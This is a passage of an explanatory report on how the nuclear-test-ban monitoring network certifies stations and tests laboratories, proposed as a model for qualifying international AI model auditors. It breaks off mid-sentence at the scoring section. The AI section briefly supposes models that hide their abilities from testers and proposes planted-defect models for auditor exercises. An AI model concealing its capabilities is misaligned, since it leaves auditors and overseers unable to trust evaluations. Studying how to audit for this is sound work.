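# Nuclear-test-ban station certification and inspection exercises, and their use for qualifying international AI model auditors

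## The treaty, its verification system and the question about AI auditors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, of any size and in any environment. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and states began signing it two weeks later. Thirty years later it is still not in force, so it does not yet bind its parties. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission of the signatory states, with a technical staff in Vienna (the Secretariat), has built most of the system for checking compliance. The Secretariat approves monitoring stations, tests laboratories and rehearses inspections, which no one may carry out until the treaty is in force. The CTBT is one of the best cases to study for preparing inspectors for a treaty that does not yet exist, including one on artificial intelligence.

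### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, in the text that Justice Canada publishes, a party may not test a nuclear weapon by exploding it, nor set off a nuclear explosion of any other kind. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. There is no lower limit. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) is explicit that the ban covers all environments and has no threshold. (CTBTO is the name of the organization that the treaty will create in Vienna; the Commission already publishes under it.)

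A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground, as *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts. The 1996 treaty bans underground tests too. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stop short of such a reaction, remain legal. This limit is clear in physics, but violations can be hard to detect from abroad because a very small chain reaction in a deep tunnel barely shakes the ground.

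### Forty-four ratifications, nine of them missing

According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators included every state that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having a power or research reactor. A reactor served as a rough sign that a country could make a bomb, and the Arms Control Association describes the group as "nuclear-capable". Under this rule, none of the 44 has to give up testing for good while another keeps the option, but any one of them can block the treaty's entry into force. The states that have ratified hold regular conferences to speed up entry into force, the fourteenth of them in September 2025, but a conference can only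 urge the remaining states to ratify.

Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified the treaty. Six of the other nine have signed it, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024): China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to "mirror" the American position. It is still a signatory, and the Arms Control Association notes that a signatory must not act against a treaty's object and purpose.

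Support elsewhere has kept growing. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Tonga is not on the Annex 2 list, so the treaty still needs nine more ratifications to enter into force.

In practice, the signatures and voluntary national moratoria restrain testing, and they have worked well. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the decades before the treaty and about a dozen in the thirty years since, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. The United States last tested in 1992 and China in 1996. India and Pakistan each held a short series in 1998. North Korea began testing in 2006 and has not tested since 2017.

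In late 2026 the moratorium still stands, but under more strain than before. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered preparations for nuclear tests. Russia's foreign ministry called the order a direct threat to the moratorium (*Захарова*, state outlet RT, 2026) and said that Russia still observes its own. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026, in remarks the association published, that the US administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, though he thought the White House was still exploring its options.

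### The four parts of verification

The treaty provides four means of checking compliance, and only one of them is working at anything like full scale.

The International Monitoring System is a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Three kinds of station detect the energy released by an explosion. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The stations send their data over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where staff analyse them and pass the results, about 14 terabytes a year, to the signatory states. The states, not the centre, judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. The network and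 the centre operate provisionally, and 307 of the 337 facilities are now certified.

CTBTO (2026) reports that the network detected all six tests that North Korea declared, and that it can now detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Consultation and clarification is a diplomatic procedure that lets a party with doubts about an event ask the other state to explain it, directly or through the organization. The treaty gives the other state 48 hours to answer a direct request. A party that is not satisfied with the answer, or prefers to skip this step, can request an on-site inspection. An international team then searches a limited area to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place there and gather facts that might help identify who was responsible. CTBTO calls this the ultimate verification measure.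 It has never been used because states cannot invoke it until the treaty enters into force.

The last part of the verification system is a modest set of confidence-building measures. States report very large chemical explosions, such as those in mining, so that analysts do not mistake them for nuclear ones. States also help to calibrate the stations. These measures are voluntary, so a state can take them now.

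A dispute in 2026 showed what the missing parts would be for. In February the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Secretariat's head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later he said that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and both far below the 500-tonne level, and that nobody could say with confidence from those data alone what had caused them. He added in the statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the treaty has mechanisms for disputed claims and smaller explosions, but that states can use them only after it enters into force.

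China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement to reject the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a network that cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes will often find nothing consistent with a test whether or not a small one took place. But the data don't support the American charge either, and Arms Control Association notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. An inspection team on the ground might have settled the matter. Without one, governments have begun to look at arrangements outside the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and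 Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

### Why the preparation comes first

The treaty requires its verification system to be operational when the treaty enters into force, so building the stations and training the inspectors cannot wait for the last ratification. This requirement is the legal basis for nearly everything the Commission does. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which holds the technical detail, even specifies that forty of the stations must be able to monitor radioactive noble gases "upon the entry into force".

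The reason for this is practical: if a ban took effect before anyone could check it, a state that complied could not know whether its rivals were complying too. The 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force are far too short to build a global network. In all of 2025, the Secretariat certified one new station, an infrasound station in China, and work started on one other. Some sites are remote, politics delays work at others, and inspectors also need years of practice.

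Nobody knows the deadline for meeting this requirement. The ninth missing ratification could come in two years, in forty, or never, and the system has to be ready whenever it comes. So the Secretariat has to keep renewing that readiness. Equipment wears out (the *Annual Report 2025* warns that the Secretariat cannot keep running stations past their useful life), methods improve, and trained people change jobs or retire. A certificate from 2005 is weak evidence about a station in 2026, and a training course from the same year is perhaps even weaker evidence about a person's current skills.

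### Instruments, laboratories and people

For the system to be ready, three different things must be fit for their work. They are easy to confuse because all three can be called "qualified".

An instrument is the simplest case, because a monitoring station either meets its written requirements or it doesn't. The requirements limit background noise, set a minimum share of data to be delivered on time, and specify that the sensor must respond in a known way to a known signal. Certification is the Secretariat's formal finding that a station meets the Commission's technical requirements. When a change, usually a renovation or new equipment, significantly affects the station's performance or its data, the Secretariat reviews that finding, a step it calls revalidation.

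The network's 16 radionuclide laboratories re-examine air samples from the stations. A laboratory whose detectors meet the specifications can still report a wrong answer if its staff prepare a sample badly or misread a spectrum. So in addition to being certified, the laboratories take a proficiency test every year. Each receives a sample whose true content the organizer knows, and the organizer compares the laboratory's report with that content. This checks the whole process, from opening the parcel to signing the result, without anyone having to inspect each step.

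People and teams are the hardest to qualify. An inspection team in the field has to decide where to look first, negotiate with officials of the inspected state who may want to keep it away from a building, protect its evidence and reach a conclusion before time runs out. No specification covers all these skills, and they can't be tested by mailing out a package. The Secretariat can instead train people and then watch them work together in a realistic exercise. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that one such exercise was under way in Namibia in November 2026, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

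New Zealand Legislation's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* (1999) defines an inspector as someone whom the Technical Secretariat has designated under the treaty's Protocol to carry out an inspection. The permanent Technical Secretariat will exist only once the treaty is in force, so strictly speaking there are no CTBT inspectors yet. The people who train and take part in exercises are surrogate inspectors, experts whom signatory states nominate to play the role of inspector until the real post exists.

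Success with one of the three does not guarantee success with another. An analyst can misread data from a certified station, and a laboratory that scores well every year can receive a sample that an inspection team took from the wrong place.

### The question about AI auditors

States might one day agree limits on artificial intelligence, such as a ban on releasing models that can help a novice build a biological weapon or that conceal their abilities from testers. Someone would then have to examine models across borders and report whether they comply. Here, an AI model auditor is a person or team who examines an AI model to establish whether it has stated safety-relevant properties. Such auditors already work for some governments and companies. An international auditor would also need evidence of competence gathered before any dispute, because a government that dislikes a finding will start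 by questioning the auditor's competence, and evidence gathered during the dispute would be far less convincing. China has not ratified the test-ban treaty, yet in February 2026 its ambassador relied on what the treaty's Secretariat had said. Doing so suited China, but an AI auditor whom rival governments chose to quote would still be in a strong position.

Could states qualify AI auditors before any AI treaty enters into force, as the Commission prepares stations, laboratories and surrogate inspectors? The nearest equivalent to a laboratory's test sample is a model with a planted defect, which the organizers train into it so that they can compare the auditors' findings with a known answer. The nearest equivalent to a field exercise would be a mock audit in which one team plays the auditors and another plays a company or government with secrets to protect. Both comparisons are plausible but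 could mislead, because AI models, unlike the physics of a nuclear explosion, change from month to month. A test that separated good auditors from bad ones last year may not do so now. How far the comparisons hold depends on the details of the nuclear methods, beginning with the simplest, the certification of a single station.

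## How a monitoring station is certified and kept certified

Certifying a monitoring station can take from a few years to nearly three decades, and three parties share the work. Technical experts from the signatory states, meeting as the Commission's Working Group B, draw up the requirements. The Secretariat checks each station against them. The host state provides the site, and an institution in that country, such as a university, runs the station under a contract with the Commission. A good part of the procedure exists because the host state supplies the people who run the station, which might one day record that state's own nuclear explosion.

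### From coordinates to a working station

The treaty lists only approximate coordinates for each station. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, engineers survey the site to fix the exact location and the technical layout. A contractor, usually chosen by international tender, then designs, manufactures and installs the equipment. The Secretariat guides and reviews the construction as it proceeds, so that the finished station has a fair chance of passing certification.

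The surveyors look for different things depending on the station's technology. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) calls for measurements of ground noise at seismic sites and of local weather at infrasound sites. For underwater microphones, the surveyors model the shape of the seabed, which can block sound. For radionuclide stations, they study the weather, the natural background radioactivity and any local man-made sources, since radioactive releases from a nearby plant could mask or imitate the traces of an explosion.

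Many seismic stations already existed when states signed the treaty, and some belonged to universities. Working Group B wanted new stations to comply from the start and existing ones to be upgraded as the budget allowed. By contrast, the Commission has had to build every station in the infrasound network.

### The written requirements

A meeting in April 1997 produced minimum specifications for every type of station. Experts from more than forty states took part, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, published the same numbers fifteen years later. The table gives the main requirements for a primary seismic station, which sends data continuously, and for a radionuclide station that collects airborne particles.

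| Requirement | Primary seismic station | Radionuclide particulate station |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency band or air flow | 0.02 to 16 Hz | 500 cubic metres of air an hour |
| Sensitivity | Instrument noise at least 10 decibels below the quietest ground noise at the site | 10 to 30 microbecquerels of barium-140 per cubic metre of air |
| Calibration | Within 5% in amplitude and 5 degrees in phase | Gamma-ray energies from 88 to 1,836 keV |
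| Rate of measurement | At least 40 samples a second | One air sample a day, measured for at least 20 hours |
| Longest delay | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Data availability over a year | At least 98%, and at least 97% on time | At least 95% |
| Limit on outages | None beyond the availability rule | 7 days in a row, 15 days a year |

The most important seismic requirement is that the instrument's own noise be at least 10 decibels below the ground's noise at its quietest, which means no more than a tenth of its power. What the station can detect is then limited mainly by the ground's noise. Because the requirement is relative to the site, a station on noisy ground can pass and still be less sensitive than one on quiet bedrock, and the specifications suggest adding sensors at noisy sites. The station's clock must also be accurate to within 10 milliseconds, because analysts locate an event by comparing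 when its waves reached different stations.

The availability rule allows a seismic station to lose about seven days of data a year. That is strict for a site without mains electricity, and Working Group B noted that availability depends heavily on power failures, lightning and the communications link. The rule is looser for auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only when the International Data Centre requests it. An auxiliary station that existed before the treaty needs only 90 percent availability, so it can lose more than a month of data a year.

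A radionuclide station works more slowly. A pump draws air through a filter for 24 hours. The filter is then left for up to a day while short-lived natural radioactivity dies away, and a germanium detector counts the gamma rays the filter still gives off. If other stations have picked up something suspicious, this wait can be cut to six hours. The sensitivity limit for barium-140, a product of nuclear fission, is 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. At that concentration, the 12,000 cubic metres of air filtered in a day would leave at most 0.12 becquerels on the filter, or about one decay every eight seconds.

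Forty of the radionuclide stations are also due to measure radioactive xenon, a noble gas that can seep out of an underground explosion even when the particles stay trapped. The detection limit is one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre. Coyne and colleagues define this kind of limit by two error rates. At that concentration, there is a 5 percent chance of missing radioactivity that is present, and the reporting threshold gives a 5 percent chance of reporting radioactivity when there is none. Working Group B was least sure about noble gases. It made 95 percent data availability a goal for these systems and left their calibration for later.

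### Testing and evaluation

The specifications set what a station had to achieve, but the experts of 1997 left open how to check it. CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999) explained this in four pages, with the details in separate manuals and guidelines for each type of station. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (2000), by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, described how this worked in practice. They were engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which prepares American stations for the Secretariat's visit.

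The process starts with extensive paperwork. The operator has to document who owns the land, where each sensor stands, how the power supply and physical security work, what spare parts are on hand, and the staff and their experience. Sandia's engineers check these documents against the Secretariat's manuals while they test the components.

These tests mostly involve giving the equipment a known input and checking the output. The engineers set a sensor beside a calibrated one and compare the two recordings. They then put two of the station's own sensors side by side. Both record the same ground motion, so any difference between their recordings is instrument noise. To test the digitizer, which turns the sensor's voltage into numbers, they apply a standard voltage and check whether the count is right. They also replace the sensor with a resistor, so that anything the digitizer still records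 is its own noise, and check its clock against a GPS-synchronized signal.

A station can perform poorly even when its components are good, so the whole installation then has to run for months, at least three in some cases, while the engineers watch for gaps, spikes and outages. If the operator changes the configuration during this time, the evaluation may take longer.

Sandia next holds a mock certification visit. Its staff check the wiring against the diagrams and the equipment against the inventory. They then interrupt the power, restart the system and cut off the GPS signal to see whether the station recovers. They also check that it stores data during a communications failure and sends the data afterwards. The United States invites the Secretariat only after the operator has fixed the problems Sandia finds. Hosts without such a national laboratory presumably find more of their problems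 during the real visit.

For that visit the Secretariat forms a Certification Team, which runs tests of its own choosing and then sends the host a formal list of issues. Some are actions the operator must complete before certification. Others are strong recommendations, requests for information or corrections to the documents. The two sides work through the list until the team is satisfied. The team then makes a recommendation to a separate Certification Group, which decides, so the people who examined the station do not approve it.

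Certification depends on judgement as well as the numbers in the table. The Secretariat may certify a station that "substantially" meets the minimum requirements, and somebody has to decide which shortcomings to list under "required" and which under "recommended". Still, most of the argument is about measurements that either side can repeat.

### Signatures, seals and what they cannot stop

Accurate data are of little use to other governments if the host could have altered them. Working Group B therefore recommended authenticating all data in the network. When only 46 stations had been certified, the CTBTO announced that tamper-proof, authenticated data were among the conditions for certification.

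Stations authenticate their data with digital signatures. A device at the station holds a private key, a secret number it uses to compute a signature for each block of data. The signature is sent to Vienna with the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the two belong together. If someone has changed even one reading on the way, the check fails. The 1997 report requires that nobody know the private key, so that even the station's operator cannot sign a false record. As Coyne and colleagues explain, the key is kept inside tamper-resistant hardware that reports any attempt to get at it. Commands sent to a station are also signed, since otherwise an outsider could, for example, start a calibration at a time of their choosing.

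A signature protects data only after it is signed. Someone could open the vault, connect a signal generator in place of the seismometer, and get a valid signature on a fake earthquake, so the equipment also needs physical protection. The digitizer and the signing device go in a tamper-protected housing, and detectors on vaults, boreholes and enclosures report to Vienna when somebody opens a lid or a door. The two measures depend on each other, so certifying a station with only one would make little sense.

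Even together, these safeguards leave a gap, which Working Group B pointed out. A host could raise the background noise around a station without touching it, for instance by running heavy machinery near a seismometer. The station would keep sending authentic data, but the noise would hide the signals. To counter this, analysts compare stations. They check whether every station that should have recorded an event did so, and closely examine signals that only one station picked up. For radionuclide stations, they can also follow the decay of natural radioactivity on the filter, which would help to reveal a substituted filter. *Putting the CTBT into practice* likewise treats the overlap between stations as a second safeguard against tampering. A station's security therefore depends partly on neighbouring stations, which its certificate does not cover.

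The Commission wanted adequate protection at a reasonable cost, and it let stations built in 1997 and 1998 add the signing equipment later. Herrington and colleagues reported problems implementing signing correctly, partly because manufacturers and station operators lacked detailed specifications from the Secretariat. Suitable devices were commercially available by 2000, a few years after the requirement was introduced.

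### One station, from coordinates to certificate

The most recent station to complete the process is IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station, an American research base on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula. The treaty fixed its coordinates in 1996. The station was installed almost thirty years later, according to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.

A team at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, which runs 21 other stations in the network, spent several years designing the Palmer station. An infrasound station needs at least four pressure sensors spread over a kilometre or more, so that analysts can work out a sound's direction from the order in which it reaches the sensors. Wind is the main source of noise, so the engineers laid hoses outward from hubs at each of Palmer's four sites to average out gusts before they reach the sensor. University of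 Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes power as the serious difficulty. The station has to be online 98 percent of the time in a place where fuel is hard to deliver. The engineers chose solar panels and batteries, so the equipment had to run on half the power other stations use.

Early in 2026 a cargo ship carried about eight tons of instruments and supplies to Antarctica, and the team followed in a 24-metre sailing boat. They levelled the rock, carried the batteries to each site by hand and finished the work in 20 days. Data began to reach Vienna in March, and the station received its certificate about seven months later, on 5 October. Those months included the Antarctic winter, when solar panels produce least, so they tested the power supply under demanding conditions.

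A Secretariat engineer, Gregory Brenn, worked alongside the Alaskans to prepare the ground for the equipment. The Secretariat therefore helps build stations that it later certifies, which would be a problem in financial auditing. It matters less here because the data go to all signatory states, whose own experts can see how well the station performs.

Remote locations have delayed other stations too. According to InDepthNews, hydroacoustic station HA04, at the French Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, was one of the Commission's longest and most complicated engineering projects. Engineers installed it in December 2016, after nearly 20 years of setbacks. Its certification completed the hydroacoustic part of the network.

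### How much of the network has a certificate

The CTBTO counts a station as installed once construction is complete and testing can start. The 321 planned stations had the following status on 31 December 2025.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
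| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **321** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** |

The 14 certified laboratories brought the total to 307 certified facilities. IS54 has since raised the number of stations to at least 294 and the number of facilities to 308. It is the last of the 39 American facilities, so the United States has completed its share of the network without having ratified the treaty. The only station certified in 2025, the infrasound station IS16, is in China, which has not ratified the treaty either.

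Certification has slowed. By Coyne and colleagues' count, the network had 42 certified primary seismic stations in April 2011, and by January 2026 it had 45. Over the same period, certified auxiliary stations rose from 99 to 110 and certified radionuclide stations from 60 to 73. Work has not started on thirteen stations, which are unlikely to be easy to certify.

Noble gas monitoring has grown faster, from three certified systems in early 2011 to 26 at the end of 2025, with another six installed and awaiting certification. The treaty's Protocol calls for 40 at entry into force. If the last ratification came now, the Commission would have 180 days to install eight more systems and certify 14, but it normally certifies one or two a year.

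### Revalidation

When operators replace broken equipment, the station differs slightly from the one that was certified. It needs revalidation if a change significantly affects how it responds to a signal, what it can detect, or the availability or quality of its data. According to Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and colleagues, in *Revalidation process for IMS waveform technologies stations*, the review has to show that the station still meets the minimum requirements set when it was certified.

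In 2025 the Secretariat revalidated ten stations and one noble gas system, and issued one new certification. Most of its certification work is now revalidation. A revalidation visit can take as much work as the original certification visit. The Australian Antarctic Program's *CTBTO inspects Macquarie Island monitoring site* describes how operators travelled with Secretariat staff to revalidate the radionuclide station on Macquarie Island, a remote Australian outpost halfway to Antarctica.

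The usual reason for revalidation is what the Commission calls recapitalization, the replacement or major renovation of worn-out or obsolete equipment. CTBTO lists 62 such projects at certified facilities in 2025, 13 of which were completed that year. They include seismic stations in Niger and Turkmenistan and noble gas systems in Mongolia and Hawaii. The Secretariat gives priority to components that fail often or whose failure would shut a station down for a long time, and lets sturdy ones run past their planned life to save money.

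A station is revalidated when something there changes, not because of age alone, so a sensor that slowly drifts out of specification does not trigger a review. Regular calibration, the status reports that stations send with their data, and the statistics that the Secretariat keeps on each station have to catch that drift. These checks are good at catching missing data but probably less good at catching data that are slightly wrong. At a 2025 conference, measurement specialists still saw gaps in calibrating instruments on site and in tracing the results back to international standards.

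### Certified stations that fail

Over 130 stations needed remote or on-site maintenance or technical support in 2025. The Secretariat also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or at risk of it, including some in well-equipped countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia. The communications network that links the stations to Vienna was available 96.6 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent. Most of the shortfall came from long power cuts and maintenance at particular sites. Excluding those sites, availability was 99.6 percent. Stations must be able to store at least seven days of data, so a broken link is more likely to delay data than to lose it. A power cut at the station may prevent data from being recorded at all.

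Some failures last much longer. The hydroacoustic station HA08, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, lost its northern cable in March 2014, and half of the station sent no data until the repair in 2026. Island stations of this type generally have cables on opposite shores because the island blocks sound from the far side, so one cable cannot stand in for the other. After the repair, CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. Yet the table for the end of 2025 already shows all eleven hydroacoustic stations as certified, so a certified station is not necessarily fully working.

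Funding is the weak point of the auxiliary seismic stations, because the treaty makes the host state pay for their regular operation and upkeep. This works reasonably well where a station belongs to a larger national or international network with its own maintenance programme, but the Secretariat acknowledges that it is a significant challenge for developing countries without one. A station that passed every test when it was new can stop sending data years later because nobody has budgeted for a new digitizer. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have given voluntary support. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation, and technicians worked to stabilize stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka.

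A host can also stop sending data by choice, or appear to. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed several people and released radioactive material. Within days, some of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the Secretariat, said operators had reported communication problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was voluntary. Two stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, later came back online and began sending the backlog of data.

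The accident was not a nuclear test, and a technical fault could explain the missing data. But it looked suspicious that several stations failed together just when their data had become embarrassing, and certification could not show why they failed. The tests that Herrington and colleagues describe establish whether a station can send authentic data, not whether its government will let it. The signatures did allow analysts to check late data as strictly as data that arrive on time. The Secretariat continued to work in Russia after the episode, and in 2025 it was replacing equipment at Bilibino and training station operators.

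### What the network recorded of North Korea's tests

Despite these failures, the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. It was incomplete throughout that period, and some of its stations were always out of order.

It could do so because no single station is essential. The primary seismic stations provide a first estimate of an event's time and location. The International Data Centre then requests recordings from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of that location, about 3,300 kilometres, and from others likely to have detected the event. Sixteen auxiliary stations recorded North Korea's second test, in May 2009. Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test* reported that analysts needed their data to confirm that the signal was man-made and not an earthquake. Some hosts struggle to maintain their auxiliary stations, but with data from 16, the analysts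 could have managed without one or two.

Proof that an explosion was nuclear has been much harder to get. After the first test, in October 2006, traces of xenon-133 took two weeks to reach Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away. The network had only ten noble gas systems. By the second test, in May 2009, it had 22, including some in China, Japan and Russia, much closer to the test site, but the Commission reported no radioactive trace, probably because the gas stayed underground. The third test was in February 2013, and xenon reached a station in Japan about 55 days later.

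The seismic network can therefore lose several stations and still locate an explosion of this size, but evidence that the explosion was nuclear may depend on one xenon detector being downwind and working that week. All six tests took place at one known site, and North Korea announced each of them. They are strong evidence that the network can detect explosions like these, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a smaller one that a government wanted to hide.

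## How laboratories are tested with samples of known content

Each of the network's 16 radionuclide laboratories is in a different country. When a station's air filter shows something unusual, the Secretariat can send the filter to one of them for a longer and more sensitive measurement. A laboratory can also measure a station's filters while that station's own detector is out of order. The laboratory charges a fee and returns an independent report, with an expert assessment of what the results mean. The laboratories analysed 4,587 particulate samples between January 2006 and July 2025, according to *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues.

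Some of the laboratories belong to organizations with an interest in the results. The British laboratory is at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, and Russia's defence ministry runs the Russian one. Other governments would want better evidence of competence than a laboratory's own assurance.

Much of that competence lies in reading a spectrum, the detector's count of gamma rays at each energy. Each radioactive nuclide (a particular isotope, such as barium-140) gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so the peaks in the spectrum show what is on the filter. But peaks overlap, and a weak one can look like a random fluctuation. Hermanspahn and Gohla (2021), in *Test Exercises (PTE)*, call deciding which nuclides are present one of the critical steps. Standard commercial software checks whether a signal stands out from the background but ignores interference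 from other nuclides, which an analyst has to spot.

### Certification

As with stations, the Secretariat certifies each laboratory against written requirements. The first draft, the UN's *Certification of IMS radionuclide laboratories* (1999), had 29 pages, and CTBTO's *Certification of radionuclide laboratories* (2002) had 89.

Greenlaw and Sanderson described the procedure in *Radionuclide Laboratory Support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty International Monitoring System* in 2000, when they were preparing a New York laboratory for it. (The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is now the American laboratory in the network.) First, the host government makes a formal arrangement with the Secretariat. The laboratory then submits its quality manual, written procedures, equipment manuals, and calibration records. Its quality system must follow ISO 17025, the international standard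 for testing and calibration laboratories. If the laboratory is already accredited, the Secretariat should need to do little more than review the existing documents.

The Secretariat also looks at the laboratory's results in earlier comparison exercises and tests whether it can send authenticated reports to Vienna in the right format. According to Inoue's *Developments in QA/QC for IMS Radionuclide Laboratories* (2017), laboratories still working towards certification also take part in the annual proficiency tests, so the Secretariat can see how they perform before deciding whether to certify them.

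Secretariat staff then visit the laboratory. They check that it matches its documents, down to the serial numbers on the instruments, and ask for two measurements. First, the laboratory measures a radioactive source that the staff have brought, using the detector and software it will use for treaty samples. Second, it measures a blank filter, which shows how small an amount it could detect. It must be able to detect 24 millibecquerels of barium-140 in a measurement of no more than seven days. That is about one decay every 42 seconds, and a fifth of what a station must be able to detect on a day's filter. The New York laboratory shielded its two detectors with ten centimetres of very old lead, which has lost most of its own radioactivity, and the detectors reached the required limit in about five days.

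If the laboratory does not meet the requirements, the Secretariat lists the deficiencies and then inspects again or reviews documents showing that the laboratory has corrected them. A major change, such as a new detector or a move to another building, requires recertification.

A laboratory needs a separate certificate for xenon. Measuring the gas takes different equipment, including detectors that register beta particles and gamma rays arriving together. Austria's laboratory was the first to qualify, in December 2014, according to Seibersdorf Laboratories' *Low Level Radioactivity Measurements*. Health Canada's *Canada raises the bar* (2023) reports that Canada's was the fifth, in June 2022. At the end of 2025, CTBTO still listed five laboratories certified for xenon, compared with 14 for particles. Only one laboratory has been added to the particle list since 2017.

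### One test, from sample to report

The Secretariat has run a particulate test every year since 2000, except in 2020. It began informal xenon tests in 2008 and made them formal in 2021.

The organizers first need a sample whose content they know more accurately than the participants can measure it. For the tests it runs for other kinds of laboratory, NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, dilutes a radioactive solution of carefully measured activity by a known factor, then calculates the activity of each sample by division. Such samples are expensive, and Aviv, Lipshtat and Vaintraub (2019), of Israel's Soreq laboratory, point out that radioactive decay and safety limit what can go into them. Fresh bomb debris is therefore nearly impossible to send by post.

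Organizers can also test laboratories by sending them only a spectrum. *Proficiency test for gamma spectroscopic analysis with a simulated fission product reference spectrum* (Karhu, De Geer and colleagues, 2006) describes a test in which laboratories analysed a simulated spectrum of an atmospheric nuclear explosion, which the organizers had computed from an old measurement of real weapons debris. Because everybody starts from the same data, this kind of test concentrates on the analysts' judgement, and it can cover almost any scenario cheaply. It can only supplement tests with physical samples, because it cannot reveal a badly prepared sample or a detector that is out of calibration.

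Since 2013, Seibersdorf Laboratories in Austria and the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States have supplied xenon gas of known activity for the tests. This is a little awkward because Seibersdorf also runs one of the laboratories being tested. A bigger problem is that the reference values were not traceable to international standards, as Gohla, Inoue and colleagues acknowledge in *Status and results of Xenon Proficiency Test Exercises*.

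*Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012* (2013) reports that in an earlier exercise the laboratories fell into two groups whose results differed by about 30 percent. Within each group the results agreed very well, even though the laboratories used different technologies. Agreement among laboratories therefore did not prove that their results were correct. If the reference value had come from one group, the other would have looked incompetent. Idaho has since begun checking its germanium detectors against a second method, mass spectrometry, according to *133Xe Noble Gas Mass Spectrometry Measurement for High Purity Germanium Detector Performance*.

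The participants know they are being tested, but not what is in the sample. In the xenon tests they all start measuring at the same time because the gas decays quickly. They may have to wait up to eight days for the last parcel to arrive. Xenon-131m has a half-life of 11.9 days, so enough of it remains after the wait. Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.1 hours, so less than a millionth of it is left after eight days. Gohla and colleagues admit that it is hard to include in a test at all, though it is one of the four xenon isotopes the laboratories are supposed to measure.

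Each laboratory reports which nuclides it found, how much of each, and how uncertain each figure is. If the sample allows it, the laboratory may also have to estimate the "zero time", the moment of the supposed explosion, which is possible because fission products decay at different rates. The Secretariat also checks whether the report arrives on time and in the required format.

### How the answers are scored

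The main score is the zeta score, which compares the laboratory's error with the uncertainty that the laboratory and the organizer have stated:

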